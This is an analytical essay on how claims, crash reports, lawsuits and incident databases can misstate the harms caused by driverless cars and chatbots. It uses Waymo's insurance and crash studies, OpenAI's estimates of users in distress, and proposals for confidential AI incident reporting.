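In the example, 12 = 0.8 × 15. Researchers rarely know the last term, the change in the claiming rate, but they can sometimes put an upper limit on it. If claims rise fivefold and the claiming rate can't have more than doubled, harm has risen to at least two and a half times its earlier level. The same equation applies to two products in the same year. If people harmed by one company's product are three times as likely to claim as people harmed by another's, the first product will seem three times as dangerous even when the two are equally safe.

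A low claiming rate, even a steady one, makes changes in the number of harms hard to detect, because small counts vary by chance. With 1,000 harms a year and a 2% claiming rate, the expected number of claims is 20, but 14 or 27 would be unremarkable. A real 20% drop in harms could easily go unnoticed for years.

### Liability claims against Waymo

Driverless cars are the best place to see how much these problems matter, because one company publishes how far its cars travel and several groups of researchers have counted what went wrong. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. With the reinsurer Swiss Re, it compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports that the human benchmark rests on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. The first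 three columns below give the results, and the last two show what the reduction would be if people were more or less likely to claim against Waymo than against an ordinary driver after the same accident.

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | If people claim twice as readily against Waymo | If people claim half as readily against Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage claims | 78 | 9 | 88% | 94% | 77% |
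| Bodily-injury claims | 26 | 2 | 92% | 96% | 85% |

The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, compared with newer cars that have automatic braking and similar aids. But the injury figures rest on only two claims, both still open when the study came out. Allowing for chance in Waymo's counts alone, the true reduction could be between about 72% and 99% for injuries and between 78% and 95% for damage.

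A rich and famous defendant should attract extra claims, which would make Waymo look worse in claims data than it is. Its cars carry its name, never flee the scene and belong to a company that can pay any ordinary award. A human driver's insurance can usually pay for minor damage too, so the difference should be small for dents and larger for serious injuries, which may exceed the policy's limit.

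Cameras probably reduce the claims paid for Waymo's cars. After a crash between two human drivers, an insurer may have only two conflicting stories and may pay a claim that its customer did not deserve. Waymo has a recording, so a driver who ran into the back of one of its cars is unlikely to succeed in blaming it. Some of the gap in claims between Waymo and human drivers could therefore come from better evidence rather than better driving. Quick settlement might also widen the gap. If a company pays for a scratched door before the owner makes any demand, there may be no claim to count, and an owner who gets a cheque within days has less reason to see a lawyer about a sore neck. But human drivers also pay for small dents privately, which lowers the human benchmark and narrows the gap.

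Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects, but they would have to be very large to explain the result. For Waymo to be no safer than a human driver, people would have to be almost nine times less likely to claim against it for damage, and 13 times less likely for injuries. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay for reasons other than responsibility. That is fair, but the errors in this measure are probably much smaller than the difference it found between Waymo and human drivers.

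The mileage figures for human drivers are another weak point, since insurers know how many cars they cover better than how far those cars go. An earlier Swiss Re comparison found that Waymo's cars had no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, and 0.78 damage claims per million miles against 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticizes this comparison for using estimated annual mileage for the human drivers, which may be inaccurate. If they drove 20% less than estimated, their claims per mile would be 25% higher and Waymo's advantage slightly larger. If they drove more than estimated, Waymo's advantage would be smaller.

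No newer claims study seems to have appeared. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for autonomous cars, still relies on the study of 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven more than ten times as far since then, so repeating the study would provide much more evidence about injuries.

### Crashes counted without claims

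Crash reports don't depend on anyone seeking compensation, but not every crash is reported. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American motor insurers fund. The data on Waymo's cars came from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the data on human drivers came from police records.

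Waymo filed reports on 372 driverless crashes on public roads over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 83% higher, but the two rates weren't comparable because Waymo's record was far more complete. Companies had to report almost any contact, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that about half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, partly because drivers fear higher premiums.

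To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the "prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Counting every crash in the raw files leads to the opposite conclusion about the same cars.

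The benchmark also changes with local reporting rules. Waymo's rate was 76% below the benchmark in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but the damage threshold for a police report was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. The gap in Phoenix may be larger partly because police there recorded more minor crashes by human drivers.

A 68% drop in crashes and an 88% drop in damage claims can both be right, because liability claims depend on fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor, or might have been, in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are mainly to blame in about half of their crashes, their rate is about 2 per million miles, and Waymo's is 90% lower. This rough estimate is very close to the claims study's result but uses no claims data. Waymo's wealth, its cameras and any quick payments either had little effect on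 the claims or roughly cancelled each other out.

The check is weakened because the companies write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the accounts filed by every operator of driverless cars. In 26 crashes, the coded data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other one, but the model's classification of the text matched in only seven. Jang therefore used the coded data to study rear-end crashes. In such crashes, human drivers strike another vehicle as often as they are struck. The driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times one struck them, so the conclusion about fault holds without relying on the companies' wording.

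Jang also found that many accounts leave out facts that would make a crash seem serious. Among crashes for which the companies' forms named a police agency, 46% were classified as not worth reporting to the police because the text never mentioned the police. Towing, by contrast, can make a crash seem more serious than it was. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, because fleet operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

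Comparisons of injury rates between driverless and human-driven cars need to correct for empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but 31 of its 64 cars were empty. Across all operators, Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injured someone.

Counting only crashes that nobody could hide, such as fatal ones, avoids most reporting problems, but there are hardly any of them. At the human rate of fatal crashes in the IIHS data, we would expect about one in 50 million miles, so a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo had none over that distance, which is weak evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's latest figures, which by its own count cover more than 270 million miles to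 the end of June 2026, put injury crashes 82% below the human benchmark and serious-injury crashes 95% below it. These figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they can't be used to update the claims study.

### Chatbot conversations and lawsuits

Chatbots have no measure of use comparable to miles driven, and their harms are much harder to see than a crash. Available figures for the most serious harms include two estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 150,000 and 70,000 people, with some overlap. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates.

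There are far fewer lawsuits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports "dozens" of private suits against OpenAI by October 2026, not all of them about mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more that month, over a 15-year-old's death and mental health harms.

Dividing the dozens by the 150,000 would not give a claiming rate, because the larger number counts people in distress and the smaller one counts accusations. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal plans may have had them for months. The reply may have helped, done nothing or made things worse, and only the last is a harm the chatbot caused. The connection between the two numbers runs through several steps:

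**harms = people in distress who use the chatbot × share who get a bad response × share of those whom the response harms**

OpenAI's 0.15% estimates the first term for one week. It can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly figure, because many of the same people will come back. For the second term, the company estimates that an update cut responses falling short of its own standards by 65% in conversations about self-harm, but it doesn't give the rate itself. Clinicians who rated the responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so even a published rate would depend on who was judging. Nobody knows the third term. Lawsuits begin after a person has come to harm and their family blames the chatbot, and a court may decide that the blame is misplaced.

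The company's estimate also depends on its detection system. If 1,000 of a million users really are planning suicide, a system that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, and 40% of those flags will be wrong. Halving the false positive rate to 0.03% lowers the estimate to 0.12%, although the users haven't changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives and warns that later measurements may not be comparable with these. Lawyers don't influence this kind of usage data, but a software update can distort it much as insurance distorts a count of claims. A company can address this at little expense by running the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

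The number of lawsuits against an AI company can change for reasons that have little to do with how often its chatbot fails. Eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that a settlement with Meta in August had made the states more eager to sue. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. A database could reasonably record them as eight events, one, or none, because the states accuse the company of a pattern of conduct rather than a single failure. Insurance has little influence here because OpenAI is wealthy, but a successful legal strategy can raise the number of suits as suddenly as a change in insurance can.

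### Counting use

The most basic correction is to divide failures by exposure, which requires companies to disclose how much people use their systems. Only Waymo publishes driverless mileage in enough detail to do this. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting to the police, but nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from that number. They want NHTSA to require mileage by month, place and type of operation. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same mix.

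For AI in general, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides an index of incidents by an index of usage and tests how much the result depends on any one or two of its components. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking growth in use for growth in danger. However, it does not correct for changes in how often people report harms or make claims. The usage index also combines uses with very different risks, so a million requests for recipes count as the same exposure as a million requests for medical advice.

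### Looking for harm without waiting for a complaint

Malpractice researchers avoided relying on the claiming rate by reading a random sample of hospital files. In *Liability and Safety*, the insurer Allianz calls for something similar for driverless cars, a Europe-wide database of all accidents in autonomous mode. Such a record needs an event that somebody will notice and a rule that requires them to write it down. A crash meets the first condition, but the clinic patient's blood clot meets it only partly, because the hospital records the clot and has no reason to ask about the booking.

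Reviewers could instead sample the clinics' messages and check how the tool ranked them, but measuring rare mistakes takes a large sample. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 messages, reviewers must read about 15,000 to estimate the rate to within half its value. If the mistake occurs once in 100,000 messages, they must read 1.5 million. No panel of doctors will do that, so software has to read the messages first, and its false positives create the same problem as in OpenAI's estimate. Teoh and colleagues called their own reading of a few hundred crash reports unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang's automated version, which used a similar test, put 26.8% of the crashes in the police-reportable group, against their 21.6%, so changing the reader raised the count by 24%.

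### Using the new exclusions

Researchers could also compare businesses whose insurers do and don't exclude AI to estimate how much losing cover reduces claims, then use that estimate to correct later counts. Suppose two groups of 1,000 clinics use the same scheduling tool for the same number of bookings, and each group faces 60 claims a year over delayed appointments. One group's insurer then excludes AI, and the next year that group faces 25 claims while the other faces 75. The first group would presumably have faced 75 too without the exclusion, so losing cover removed two thirds of its claims. Researchers could then multiply later claims against clinics without AI cover by three before comparing them with claims against clinics that have it.

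Comparing clinics that lose cover with clinics that keep it works only if the groups are alike and the harm per booking stays equal. Clinics that lose cover may stop using the tool, so claims have to be counted per booking. They may instead use it more carefully, because they would now pay for its mistakes, which would reduce the harm. Researchers should also count every claim over a delayed appointment, whether or not it mentions AI. Otherwise, they would miss claims in which lawyers left out the software so that an insurance policy would still apply, and wrongly count those patients as not claiming.

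Researchers could get an answer soonest from claims-made policies, because an exclusion affects claims reported in the year it starts. No one seems to have published this kind of comparison for AI yet.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two lists of incidents:

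**estimated total = entries on list A × entries on list B ÷ entries on both**

If a regulator's list has 200 incidents, a hospital survey has 150 and 30 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30, or 1,000. The regulator's list includes 30 of the survey's 150 incidents, or a fifth, so it probably includes a fifth of all incidents. This method works only if researchers have enough detail to match the entries and being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other.

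Lawsuits break that second condition. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, 100 of which lead to a lawsuit. Court cases make news and prompt official reports, so suppose each list includes 80% of the harms with a lawsuit and 5% of the rest. Each list then has 125 entries, and about 66 appear on both, mostly because both lists include the same court cases. The formula therefore gives a total of about 240 harms. If the number of lawsuits doubles while harm stays the same, the estimate rises by 30%, to about 310, even though the method is meant to correct for changes in claiming.

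Estimating the two groups separately solves this in principle. But only about two of the 900 harms without a lawsuit would appear on both lists, and if chance made it one or four, the estimate for that group would double or nearly halve. Being on one list can also make a harm less likely to be on the other. For example, a company that expects a lawsuit might stop filing voluntary reports, which would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too high. The public AI incident collections suit this method poorly because they largely draw on the same news.

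### Confidential reports on the aviation model

American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and reads the reports, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aviation and imposes penalties. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that someone reports promptly. CSIS proposes a two-track AI incident database modelled on this system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also recommends a voluntary, anonymous database there.

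A major benefit of letting people report mistakes without naming the clinic is that the reports could include near misses. A nurse who catches the scheduling tool's mistake in time could report it without involving a lawyer or insurer. Reports like hers could show, long before anyone sues, which kinds of messages the tool gets wrong.

CSIS hopes that its database will supply the missing figures on the frequency and size of losses, but voluntary reports can't show how often losses occur, because the share that gets reported is unknown and can change. If a hospital chain tells its nurses to use the reporting system, reports will jump even if the AI tool hasn't changed. The frequency figures would have to come from compulsory reports combined with data on how much the tools are used.

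The offer that persuades pilots to report may also be less attractive to AI companies. A regulator can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, but a software company mainly fears lawsuits, and a regulator's promise does not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from demanding a copy of the report. Congress would probably have to protect the reports by law, but if the protection were too broad, companies could hide evidence from people they had injured.

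### Recording what prompted each report

The easiest way to improve any of these records would be to add a question to the form asking what led the person to report. The answers could include a lawyer's letter, an insurer's request, a news story and the company's own monitoring. Suppose a database receives 100 reports one year, 10 of them prompted by lawyers or insurers, and 180 the next year, 90 of them prompted that way. There are 90 other reports in both years, which suggests that the rise came from stimulated reporting and not from more harm.

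Some proposals would have insurers require logs and incident reports as a condition of coverage. A company that bought such a policy would start reporting failures that its uninsured competitor never looked for, so it would seem more dangerous.

The answers would be incomplete, as they are in the FDA's databases, where the filer is often unknown. Discarding the prompted reports would also exclude real injuries. Patients who would once have written to the regulator themselves may now leave it to their lawyers, so unprompted reports could fall even if the tool injured as many people as before.
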